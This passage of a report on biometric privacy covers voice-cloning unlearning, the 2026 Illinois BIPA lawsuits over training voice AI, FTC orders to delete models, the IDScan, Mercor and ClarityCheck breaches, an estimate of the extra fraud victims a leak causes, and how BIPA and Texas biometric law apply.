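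*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the first study of unlearning for models that clone a voice from a clip, found that a model retrained without the chosen speakers could still copy them when given a recording. The researchers therefore trained the model to respond to those speakers' clips with varying voices instead of their own. It stopped imitating them and still cloned other people well.

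With this kind of forgetting, a system has to recognise a person's voice to refuse to copy it, so it must keep something that distinguishes that voice. A company therefore can't both forget a customer completely and meet a request that its model never imitate them.

A model altered to remove a person may still be able to reproduce them. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods*, tested several techniques for removing a subject from an image generator and recovered the "erased" subjects without changing the models' parameters. The result may not hold for speech, but a company that claims to have removed a voice should expect to be asked how hard anyone tried to recover it.

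### What the 2026 lawsuits allege

These distinctions are now before the American courts. In May 2026, seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators, including the broadcaster Carol Marin and the narrator Lindsey Dorcus, sued nine companies over voice AI. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists the defendants as Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. The suits rely mainly on BIPA, the Illinois law that requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint.

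Musicians have brought similar claims against Suno, Udio and Google. Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, called the biometric approach novel in ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*. He said it might let plaintiffs avoid the fair use defence, which is common in copyright cases.

The plaintiffs who sued Meta on 12 May make the storage claim most plainly. According to the *Complaint* (2026), written by their law firm, Loevy & Loevy, the plaintiffs' voiceprints are "encoded in the parameters" of four Meta models, so the biometric data and the product have become the same thing. The plaintiffs ask the court to make Meta destroy the models or retrain them without the data. Some steps in their argument are stronger than others.

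#### Whether Meta used the recordings

The plaintiffs allege this "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but have no direct proof. Loevy & Loevy argue that Meta's published research describes training on long, clean recordings of single speakers, that the plaintiffs' work fits this description and is easy to find online, and that Meta has not disclosed its sources. These points make the claim plausible but do not prove it.

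The companies have focused on this gap in the evidence. Apple's lawyers say that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training data* (2026). Meta told the same outlet that the claim against it was incorrect. The objection is fair, but only the companies know what they used. If a judge lets the cases proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over documents, training records could quickly show whether the recordings were used.

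#### Whether training extracted a voiceprint

The plaintiffs argue that the numbers a speech model uses to represent a speaker are voiceprints, regardless of what engineers call them. BIPA covers voiceprints but doesn't define them. In its motion to dismiss the musicians' case over its music generator Lyria, Google (2026) argues that a voiceprint must isolate one person's vocal features and be able to identify that person. It adds that the musicians themselves describe Google's process as anonymising recordings, cutting them up and mixing them together.

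Much depends on how each model is designed. Some cloning models compute a speaker embedding, a list of numbers representing the voice, from every clip. Most people would call that embedding a voiceprint if a recognition system could use it to identify the speaker. According to Loevy & Loevy, Voicebox, one of the four Meta models, learns by filling in hidden parts of speech from the surrounding audio. A company could train a model that way without computing a separate embedding for each speaker.

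A company may also have computed embeddings to sort recordings by speaker while preparing the data, then deleted them. That could still be unlawful collection, so the plaintiffs could win even if the court found that the finished model stored nobody's voice.

#### Whether the parameters hold the voiceprints

Loevy & Loevy's main evidence is that Voicebox can copy a voice from a two-second clip, which they say would be impossible unless the model had learned to represent speakers' identities. They are right about that, but the plaintiffs also conclude that the model stores people's voiceprints. Voicebox can copy people who weren't in its training data, so its ability to copy a voice doesn't show that it has stored that person's voiceprint.

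A trained model's size doesn't show whether people can be recovered from it. An 800-million-parameter model takes up about 3.2 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, far too little to store the audio it learned from. But a voiceprint of 512 numbers takes up only 2 kilobytes, so the same space could hold more than 1.5 million of them.

Better evidence would be a model that produced Marin's voice from her name alone, or copied her noticeably better than it copied similar broadcasters absent from its training data. The plaintiffs can't run such a test on Voicebox, because Meta has not released it. Google points out that the musicians identify no recognisable singer in the output of Magenta RealTime, an 800-million-parameter relative of Lyria that anyone can download. This point is weaker than it looks, because Google itself describes the model as unlikely to sing actual words.

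These plaintiffs' voices are also more likely than most people's to be stored in a model. Dorcus has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. If each lasted ten hours and all of them were in Voicebox's training data, she would account for about 4% of the 50,000 hours of English speech that Meta reported. A customer who contributed 30 seconds would account for one part in 6 million. If repetition makes a model more likely to memorize voices, as it does with pictures, a prolific narrator has reason to worry, while that customer has very little.

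Courts in Europe have considered the same question under copyright law. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, which they reproduced almost word for word in response to simple requests. Both rulings were open to appeal, and neither concerned biometric data. The Munich case suggests that a plaintiff who can show reproduction has a much better chance than one who relies on how training works.

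#### Suno and the names of musicians

The lawsuit closest to testing whether a model can reproduce a person is in Massachusetts, where Jason Isbell, David Lowery and other musicians are suing Suno. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that they allege Suno's latest model still accepts their names. A request for "Franz Nicolay" produced folk-punk with accordion, and one for "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics.

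Suno says that its current models turn an artist's name into a general description of the music. That would explain both results. A model can link Nicolay's name to a style, accordion folk-punk, without storing anything of his voice. To show that the model stores his voice, the musicians would need output that listeners take for Nicolay singing.

### The rulings so far

No reported ruling has decided whether a model's parameters can contain a voiceprint. The nine Chicago cases were before seven judges in August 2026, when Apple asked for a single judge to take them all. Google and Meta had asked for dismissal in late July, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Moreno's *Udio Urges Illinois Court To Ax AI Music Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that Udio mainly argues that an Illinois court has no authority over how the company developed its technology.

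Two recent rulings help the plaintiffs less than the headlines suggest. The judge in the Suno case denied the company's motion to dismiss on 25 November because the musicians had filed a new complaint the day before, which left the motion out of date. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October a California judge rejected Google's attempt to end a suit by the former radio host David Greene over a voice in its NotebookLM product. Greene still has to prove his claims.

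Courts have ruled both ways in related cases. In August, the federal appeals court for Illinois upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. The ruling helps companies when the people suing them can't show what went into a model. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta similarly wants a judge to dismiss a suit over Facebook and Instagram photos, arguing that the users can't show it trained on theirs.

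The plaintiffs have some support from California, where a judge refused in 2026 to decide *Delgado v. Meta*, an older voiceprint case, in Meta's favour without a trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a law firm's advice to employers, concludes that companies run a risk when they process voices in ways that could identify people, even if they never identify anyone. If the Chicago judges adopted that reading, Google's argument would be weaker, because the plaintiffs would have to show only that the data could identify people.

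### Orders to delete a model

The demand that Meta destroy or retrain its models has precedents, though not from private lawsuits. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has several times ordered companies to delete models and the data used to train them.

The FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos, is the agency's closest to the Illinois cases. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without making this clear, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face templates of users who had not agreed to face recognition, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

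Other orders follow the same pattern:

- In 2019, the FTC told Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy the data it had taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it.
- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.
- In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the pictures from its shop face recognition system and the models it had developed from them.

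In each of these cases, the FTC acted because of how the company had obtained or used the data. It did not have to show that a customer's face or record could be recovered from the model. The Illinois plaintiffs could ask for the same remedy on the same basis, which would be stronger than the claim that the models contain their voices.

Most of the precedents are also settlements, so in those cases no judge decided whether the FTC could have forced deletion on a company that fought it. Everalbum's models served one small business, whereas Loevy & Loevy says Meta's models were trained on the voices of millions of people. BIPA lets a judge order any relief that seems appropriate, but a judge may hesitate to destroy products used by a billion people for seven plaintiffs when the law also provides for damages.

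Retraining is possible, and Suno says it built its September 2026 model from scratch on licensed music. A retrained Voicebox would no longer benefit from the narrators' recordings or hold any trace of them, but it would probably imitate the narrators as well as the old one does. Anybody with two seconds of an audiobook could still use it to copy the narrator's voice.

### The invented company's suppliers

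The invented company's inventory doesn't list a trained model, and the company may believe it has none. But its liveness-detection supplier receives every customer's selfie video, its transcription supplier receives every customer's speech, and either supplier may use this data to improve its own products. The company should ask both whether they do, and check whether their contracts allow it.

If suppliers have trained a model on customers' faces or voices, the danger depends on what the model outputs. A liveness detector returns a verdict and a transcription model returns text, so neither gives an impersonator an easy way to recover a face or a voice. A recognition model with a separate output for each customer would be riskier. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information*, rebuilt faces from a small model trained to name 40 people,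 and the best human judges picked the right person from a line-up 95% of the time. That model was an easy target because it covered so few people and had a separate output for each.

A supplier that trains a face or voice generator on customers' data should test it before release by generating many likenesses, without giving it a sample of anyone's face or voice, and comparing them with the customers' templates. Some will match by chance. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, one invented face would match about 200 of 200,000 customers, and at 1 in a million, about one face in five would match somebody. The supplier should therefore set aside a random tenth of the customers before training, as a control group. If generated faces match the customers used in training at no higher a rate than those left out, the test provides no evidence that the model reproduces them.

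A clean result would justify a low rating for the model, well below that of the selfie videos and recordings used to train it. It wouldn't make the training lawful if the customers had never agreed to it.

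## Estimating what a leak adds to what is already public

Many people's faces are already online, in profile pictures, staff pages and friends' holiday albums, and so are many voices. One photo or a few seconds of speech can be enough for a fake, so fraudsters seem to have little reason to steal from a company what they can find with a search engine, and a leak might put customers in little more danger than before. The Arup fraud described earlier supports this view, since Hong Kong police said the fraudsters built the fake executives from publicly available footage.

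The objection holds for people like Arup's executives, who appear in recorded talks and whom fraudsters target individually. It is less convincing for a company's whole customer base, because some customers have published almost nothing and the company's records contain things that public profiles don't.

### What a company's record has that a public photo lacks

Someone making a moving likeness would prefer the invented company's selfie video to a cropped profile picture, but the video's better quality adds little if the target already posts videos, which are nearly as good.

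Coverage matters more, because a leak can include people whose faces aren't already public. Someone who has never posted a photo, or who shares photos only with friends, may still have to show their face to open a bank account, and the company may then hold the only images of them that a stranger could get. The gap is probably wider for voices, because someone can have hundreds of pictures online and no recordings of their speech.

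For fraud against banks, the verified identity attached to each record may matter most, since an impersonator who starts from a social media photo still has to find the person's legal name, date of birth and document number.

A fraudster can research one target in an afternoon. Doing the same for 200,000 people means collecting their photos, ruling out others with the same name and finding out where each person banks. In a stolen database, that work is already done. A leak therefore probably adds least to a fraud aimed at one prominent person and most to frauds that target thousands of ordinary people and need to fool only a few of them.

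### IDScan.net's identity documents

IDScan.net is a Louisiana company whose customers, such as car rental firms and cannabis shops, use it to check visitors' identity documents. On 1 September 2026, *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (Krebs, 2026) reported that a dark-web service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences and over 10 million identity cards. The sellers advertised documents on more than 170 million people and claimed to have been copying new data from a verification company for over a year.

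Krebs checked these claims as far as an outsider could. An empty search on Nexus returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, or about 172 million records, which fits the advertised total. He looked up friends and relatives with their permission and found nine, who all confirmed that they had travelled on or very near the date attached to their files. His own record held ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet pictures of the front and back of his licence. The sellers clearly had real documents and a very large number of records, but the number of people in the data may differ from the number of records.

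IDScan has confirmed much less. In a filing to the Illinois attorney general, it estimated that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people, according to Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*. Gonzales (2026), in *IDScan Breach Filing*, reported 13 million later in September. For both sides to be right, each person would need 10 to 12 licence records on average. A regular at a cannabis shop could accumulate that many, but it seems high for people who hire a car once a year. IDScan did not explain how it reached its estimate, and it said it had not seen all the stolen data.

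IDScan's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), updated on 29 September, gives the period of access as 4 April to 2 September 2026 and VeriScan as the only product affected. It lists names, contact details, dates of birth and document numbers as possibly involved. It doesn't mention photographs, although Nexus was selling pictures of the documents. IDScan says it is not aware of any misuse.

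A car rental desk scanned Krebs's licence in June 2025. If IDScan is right about when the intruders got in, it still had the scan at least nine months later. If the sellers are right, the theft went unnoticed for more than a year. Long storage seems to be common in this business. Smalley (2026) reported in November, in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*, that Krebs had since found more than two dozen verification firms that store scanned documents, often by default, and that their business customers often have to pay extra to prevent it.

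Muncaster (2026), in *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan*, reported the first lawsuits by victims within a week. IDScan pointed out in its first notice that full access to the data required payment, which Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, took as an attempt to play down the incident. Fraudsters normally buy stolen data, so the remark offers victims little comfort. Nexus disappeared after Krebs's article, but anyone who had already bought a record still has it.

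These records give an impersonator poor images but useful identity details. A licence photo is small, shows one angle and may be years old, and it comes with no voice. But Nexus supplied the name and the face together. Zach Edwards, a privacy researcher whose own licence was on sale, told Whittaker that linking names, addresses and photos made the breach particularly damaging. Somebody with that collection could identify people in photos they had posted anonymously. Krebs also found the licence of Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. His photo adds nothing to the images already in the news every day, but his licence details might add something.

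### Mercor's recorded interviews

Mercor recruits specialists to prepare training data for AI companies and uses AI to interview them. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed a breach. Criminals had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI services, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The samples it published included two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI.

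Mercor later confirmed that someone had taken personal data, but did not confirm that it included faces or voices. In its letter to those affected (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026), the company wrote that an intruder had access between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The copy filed in Massachusetts has a blank where each letter named the kind of data taken. In a public update on 25 June, Mercor (2026) said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use.

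The lawsuits go further. One complaint, summarised in *Mercor Data Breach* by Hausfeld, the law firm behind it, alleges that the thieves took recorded interviews, facial biometric data and government identity documents, with video and identity files making up about three terabytes. At least seven class actions had been filed by late April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. One alleges that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

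These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nolan equates one terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so three terabytes would hold roughly 3,000 hours. If an interview lasts 20 minutes, that is about 9,000 interviews, or 0.2% of five million experts. Even 40,000 people would be under 1%. Mercor could truthfully call either number a limited subset, but the leak would still contain a large collection of recordings of named people talking to a camera.

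If the allegations are true, this is the incident closest to the invented company's situation, because it exposed face, voice and identity document together. Ben Colman, the head of Reality Defender, said that Mercor had given criminals "the keys to creating deepfakes of countless people", according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. He predicted attacks within weeks or months. He has a commercial interest in the warning because his company sells deepfake detection, but he may still be right that the material could be used for deepfakes, since a generator needs little source data.

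### ClarityCheck's open store of photos

Data can leak without a break-in. In August 2026, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found 9,042,977 image files that anybody could open, according to TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach*. They belonged to ClarityCheck, a US service that people use to look up a phone number or find out who is in a photo. The company closed access after Fowler told it.

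According to The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed*, Fowler could not tell whether anyone else had downloaded the files because he had no public access logs to review. The number of people pictured is also unknown. ClarityCheck says the files include duplicate, cropped and resized copies, according to Gridinsoft's *ClarityCheck Left 9 Million Face-Image Files Exposed*. The files totaled 450 gigabytes, an average of about 50 kilobytes each, which is typical of a small picture on a web page.

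The objection that the data was already public applies more strongly to the ClarityCheck incident than to the other two. Many of the files were profile pictures and screenshots, so they had probably been online before. Others were scans of printed photographs, which may never have been online, and some showed children. People who upload a picture to find out who it shows are usually uploading somebody else's face, so many of the people pictured may never have heard of ClarityCheck.

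A picture can also identify someone without a name attached. Fowler told Information Security Buzz that a face differs from most personal data because it can be used to search for other information about the person. Anyone with the picture can run a reverse image search and may find their name and other details. A separate ClarityCheck flaw, reported by WIRED, had made this easier because it could reveal possible phone numbers and addresses for a given name.

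### Criminals who have made fakes from captured faces

None of these three companies has reported a fake made from its data, so an assessor looking for documented misuse has to use cases where criminals gathered the material themselves.

In February 2024, the security company Group-IB described a family of phone malware it named GoldPickaxe. The apps posed as government services, mainly in Thailand, and persuaded victims to record their faces and photograph their identity documents. They also intercepted text messages. Group-IB concluded that the criminals used face-swapping software to turn the recordings into deepfakes, and Thai police said that criminals were using captured face scans to get into bank accounts. The criminals did not need the phones' own face templates because the victims filmed themselves. Group-IB also reported that a person in Vietnam lost the equivalent of more than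 $40,000 after doing a face scan in a malicious app. It suspected the same gang but could not confirm this.

Hong Kong police have described a case that needed even less. A group used eight identity cards, all reported lost by their owners, to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. At least 20 times, it used AI to imitate the cardholder in a face check. Group-IB later counted more than 1,100 attempts to pass one Indonesian financial institution's face check with altered photos from identity documents. Because this is a count of attempts, it doesn't show how many victims there were.

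In each case the criminals had a face together with an identity document, the combination that Nexus sold. They also had other information, such as a card number or the codes in a victim's text messages. This suggests that a leak of unnamed faces would be much less useful to this kind of fraudster.

These criminals all worked from pictures or video, and the reporting on IDScan, Mercor and ClarityCheck does not describe anyone rebuilding faces or voices from stolen templates. Template inversion therefore belongs in the estimate as something researchers have shown to be possible.

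### Extra victims at the invented company

The estimate multiplies three numbers:

extra victims = people × chance of a leak × added chance of misuse

A victim here is a customer whom somebody impersonates, whether the customer or someone else loses the money. The estimate also needs a fixed period, which is five years in this example. With invented values, the company's figure is 200,000 × 0.05 × 0.0015 = 15.

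The chance of a leak depends on how many organisations hold the data. Mercor's intruder got in through third-party software. The invented company's inventory lists a cloud host, two suppliers that receive samples, a review contractor and a backup supplier. If each had an independent 1% chance of a leak over the five years, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. This overstates the danger a little, because a leak at the transcription supplier would expose speech but no faces.

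The added chance of misuse is the chance that somebody impersonates a customer after a leak, minus the chance that somebody would have done so without it. If the first is 0.0020 and the second 0.0005, the leak adds 0.0015. The objection about public data matters here because the two chances may be almost equal for a customer whose face and voice are all over the internet.

An average of 15 extra victims can mislead a manager, because the company will probably never see that number. Among twenty identical companies, we would expect one to have a leak, with about 300 extra victims, and the other nineteen to have no extra victims. The table shows how the average and the number of extra victims per leak change with the added chance of misuse.

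| Added chance of misuse | Extra victims if the whole store leaks | Average, with a 5% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 20 | 1 |
| 0.0015 (15 in 10,000) | 300 | 15 |
| 0.01 (1 in 100) | 2,000 | 100 |

The results in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 100, and the incidents above don't rule out either. A single figure for all customers also hides differences in risk between them. Suppose 40,000 customers have both face and voice online, 100,000 have only photos online and 60,000 have neither, and a leak raises their chances of becoming victims by 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.003 respectively. The leak would then produce 20, 100 and 180 extra victims in the three groups. The total is still 300, but the people with nothing online make up 30% of the customers and 60% of the extra victims. If its lawyers agree, the company can test a split like this by searching for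 a few hundred randomly chosen customers and counting how many have a public photo or recording.

If only the matching database leaked, the last factor would be smaller, because the thief would have rebuilt faces at best and no names.

### What fraud statistics can settle

National figures help rule out extreme estimates. The Federal Trade Commission received about 850,000 reports of impostor scams in 2024, roughly one for every 400 people in the US. Many of those scams needed only a convincing text message, not a generated face or voice.

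Suppose the IDScan breach affected 13 million people. If it raised each person's chance of being impersonated within a year by 5 percentage points, there would be 650,000 extra victims. If most of those cases were reported, the commission's count would rise by about three quarters, which people would notice. An increase of 0.15 percentage points would mean 19,500 extra victims, or about 2% of the count, and 0.01 points would mean 1,300. Changes that small would be impossible to distinguish from other changes in the number of reports. The statistics could therefore rule out a very pessimistic estimate, but they can't show whether the top or the middle row of the table is right.

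Even those comparisons are loose, because the reports measure something different. When a fraudster clones a man's voice to trick his mother, she is the one who complains, and he may not know that anyone copied it. If the fraudster opens an account in his name, the case may count as identity theft instead. Many victims never report anything. Most important, a victim can rarely tell whether the fraudster's material came from a leak or from a public video.

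The companies' reassurances have the same weakness. IDScan says it is not aware of any misuse and Mercor says it has no evidence of fraud, but 19,500 people could fall victim to fraud without any of them knowing that IDScan had held their licence.

A bank could learn more by comparing customers whose data leaked with similar customers whose data didn't. If each group had 200,000 people and the unaffected group had 100 impersonations a year, a leak that raised each person's yearly chance of being impersonated by 0.0015 would produce about 400 cases in the affected group, too large a difference to be chance. An increase of 0.0001 would produce about 120 cases, which could easily be chance.

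Until it has such evidence, the invented company should record its estimate as between 1 and 100 extra victims, with 15 as a placeholder. It can still act despite this wide range, because deleting the samples of a tenth of its customers, such as those who have closed their accounts, would cut the estimate by about a tenth whatever the true value of the last factor.

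## Deciding which privacy laws apply and what a violation costs

A company can owe money for collecting face or voice data even if nobody steals it. Its legal cost therefore depends much more on where its customers live and what they agreed to than on the estimated number of extra victims. In the US, Illinois needs the closest attention because its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) lets individuals sue for fixed sums.

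### What BIPA covers

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) protects biometric identifiers, which it limits to retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also protects biometric information, meaning any information a company bases on these identifiers and uses to identify someone, however it is stored.

The Act excludes photographs, written signatures, descriptions such as height or eye colour, and data captured from patients in health care. Information derived from an excluded item isn't biometric information either. Courts have generally treated the face geometry computed from a selfie as an identifier in its own right, though a literal reading of the Act might seem to exempt it. In *Sosa v. Onfido* (2022), a federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss a suit against a firm that compared people's selfies with their identity documents,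 much as the invented company does.

BIPA does not apply to state and local government or to financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. A bank may therefore be exempt while the supplier that checks selfies for it is not.

Section 15 sets five duties:

- (a) A company must publish a written policy with a retention schedule. It must destroy the data once it has served its original purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.
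- (b) Before collecting the data, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and obtain a written release. An electronic signature is enough.
- (c) A company may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data. Consent is no defence.
- (d) A company may not disclose the data unless the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person requested, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it.
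- (e) A company must protect the data with the reasonable care usual in its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information, such as account numbers.

The invented company's depth scans probably break the rules on both retention and consent. Nobody there knows why it kept the scans and nobody set a time limit, so it can hardly have told customers why it would keep them or for how long. Any release customers signed probably doesn't cover these files.

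BIPA's categories match the danger of impersonation badly, as a comparison with the inventory shows.

| Data held | Likely position under BIPA | Use to an impersonator |
|---|---|---|
| Face template | Covered, because the company uses it to recognise customers | High if outsiders can run the recognition model |
| Depth scan | Probably covered, because it measures the shape of the face | Low |
| Selfie video and stills | Probably excluded, until somebody computes face geometry from them | High |
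| Speech recording | Disputed | High |

BIPA names photographs but not video, so its treatment of selfie videos has to be inferred. Even so, a company could comply fully with the Act and still keep the files a fraudster would most want.

### The record in *Zellmer*

Many BIPA cases depend on whether the data can identify anyone. Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature, which proposed names for people in pictures, converted his face into a string of numbers that the company called a face signature. It compared the signature with the stored face templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition, then deleted the signature whether or not it found a match.

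Zellmer lost in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. But the judges rejected the lower court's reason for ruling against him, that no company could get consent from every stranger in a photo. They wrote that BIPA protects any "person" as well as any "customer", so non-users can sue. This should concern any service that handles group photos or records meetings with guests.

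The court then rejected Zellmer's argument that every scan of face geometry is an identifier because the Act lists such scans. It reasoned that an identifier, in the ordinary meaning of the word, is something that identifies, and that everything on the list is unique to one person. The Act therefore doesn't cover a face scan that can't identify anybody.

Meta's evidence on that point was a declaration from Gary McCoy, a Facebook product manager. He stated that a face signature contains no measurements of the eyes, nose or other features, that it "cannot be reverse-engineered", that Facebook doesn't store it, and that Facebook can't identify non-users from it. Zellmer pointed out that signatures could predict age and gender, that Facebook's system marked some faces as "recognizable", and that it recorded where in the photo each face appeared.

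The judges pointed out that none of these shows who somebody is. Marking a picture as recognizable meant only that it contained a usable face. The system had also once matched Zellmer to a woman. He offered no other evidence, so the court found no factual dispute for a trial to settle and ruled for Meta "on the record before us". The opinion does not discuss any expert evidence about template inversion.

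### What inversion research means for similar claims

McCoy's claim that face signatures can't be reversed would be much harder to defend against an expert witness. By 2024, researchers had been rebuilding faces from the templates of modern recognition models for several years. Facebook was also in a better position than most attackers in those studies, because it owned the model that computed the signatures. Nobody has published an inversion test on that model, so the research doesn't prove McCoy wrong, but it gives a judge good reason to doubt such a claim when it is unsupported.

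Zellmer might have lost even if every face signature could be turned back into a picture. Facebook already had the photo it computed the signature from, so reversing the signature would have given it only a worse copy, and neither picture has a name attached. A face signature identifies someone if there is a named template to compare it with, and Facebook made templates only for its users.

The same reasoning works against a company that stores its customers' templates. The invented company's 512 numbers identify a customer each time the matcher accepts a login, without anyone rebuilding a face. Arguing that the numbers are irreversible would therefore be both doubtful and largely irrelevant. The Ninth Circuit made this distinction when it contrasted Zellmer's case with *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), in which Facebook users alleged that the company had made face templates of them. The court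 called this the "very substantive harm" that BIPA targets.

Inversion research could matter more to a company that stores faces as numbers without names, such as a shop that counts returning visitors. If someone can turn those numbers into recognisable faces and search for them online, the claim that the data can't identify anybody looks weak. The results would depend on the recognition model, so each side would need evidence about the particular system.

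*Zellmer* also left open whether a company "collects" data that it deletes within a fraction of a second. Illinois courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of an Illinois law. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, predicted that BIPA litigation would slow down a lot if other courts followed *Zellmer*, and that appeals courts might split if they distinguished it.

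### Voice messages and the *Delgado* case

Two years later, a judge applied the same test and let a case against Meta proceed. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger, alleges that Meta took her voiceprint when she used audio features, for example to dictate messages. According to *Delgado v. Meta Platforms* (2024), an early ruling by the federal district court in northern California, she wants to represent a group that includes everyone in Illinois from whom Meta obtained "Digital Voice Data". That phrase could cover ordinary recordings.

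Meta argued that BIPA doesn't apply to "mere voice recordings" and that it never used Delgado's recordings to identify her. In May 2026, Judge Susan Illston refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial. Barnes & Thornburg quote her as writing that "BIPA applies if it could", meaning if Meta could identify Delgado, whether or not it did. Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and systems that estimate which records belong to the same person. The judge also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint exists only if the user has formally enrolled her voice.

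Meta asked to make an immediate appeal, and Illston refused in July. She said *Zellmer* had already set the legal standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). The Ninth Circuit had ruled only on the evidence in Zellmer's case, after the two sides had exchanged it, so the two results are consistent. Zellmer couldn't show that the data might identify him, while Delgado has shown enough for a trial, though she has not yet proved that Meta took a voiceprint.

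Part of the reasoning in *Delgado* is open to challenge. A recording saved under a user's account identifies her by the name on the account, not by her voice, and a typed message would identify her in the same way. If a link to an account were enough, nearly every voicemail system would hold voiceprints, which is hard to reconcile with a law that covers only biological measurements. Evidence that Meta's systems could recognise the voice itself would be a firmer basis. Illston declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, so the invented company can't be sure whether its recordings, which are all linked to customer numbers, count as voiceprints.

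In a case against Apple, a court has certified a class over Siri's feature vectors, the lists of numbers that the software computes from speech. These look more like voiceprints than Delgado's messages do, because a program has already reduced the voice to measurements. Certification lets many people's claims go forward together, but it doesn't mean that Apple broke the law. In 2025, a federal judge in Seattle also certified a class of Alexa users, whose claims fall under Washington's consumer protection law and concern recordings they say they never meant to make. Plaintiffs with recordings but no voiceprints may do better under consumer protection laws.

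A claim that looks plausible in a complaint can still fail once a judge sees the evidence. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, people in Illinois had phoned the financial company John Hancock, which used Amazon's call-centre service, Amazon Connect. They alleged that the service used technology from another firm, Pindrop, to voiceprint them. The claim survived Amazon's first attempt to have it dismissed but failed before trial. Because the plaintiffs sued Amazon as a supplier, other suppliers should assess their own legal exposure rather than rely on the company the customer calls to get consent.

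### Texas

Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act protects almost the same identifiers as Illinois's law, including voiceprints. A company must inform people and get their consent, which needn't be in writing, before it captures an identifier for a commercial purpose. It must destroy the identifier within a reasonable time, and no later than a year after the purpose for collecting it ends. Illinois requires destruction as soon as the purpose has been met, or within three years of the customer's last contact with the company if that comes first.

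Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas law, and the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. If 10,000 of the invented company's customers lived in Texas and each counted as one violation, the maximum would be $250 million. However, the attorney general has many other companies to pursue.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, amended the state's biometric law. Under the amended law, a person hasn't consented merely because their picture or recording is available online, unless they made it public themselves. The law also exempts biometric identifiers used in developing and training AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys a system to identify a specific individual.

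This exemption seems to favour the models that could be most useful to an impersonator. The developer of a face recognition model probably can't rely on it, because the model identifies people. The developer of a voice-cloning model has a good argument that the exemption applies, because imitating somebody isn't obviously the same as identifying them. In Illinois, plaintiffs are suing over that kind of training, according to the law firm BLB&G (2026).

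If a company captures identifiers under the training exemption and later uses them for another commercial purpose, the Texas rules on possession and destruction apply, along with the penalties. The Act separately exempts AI systems developed or deployed to prevent fraud and identity theft, which could cover a liveness detector. The invented company shouldn't rely on that exemption for depth scans that nobody uses.

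### The European Union

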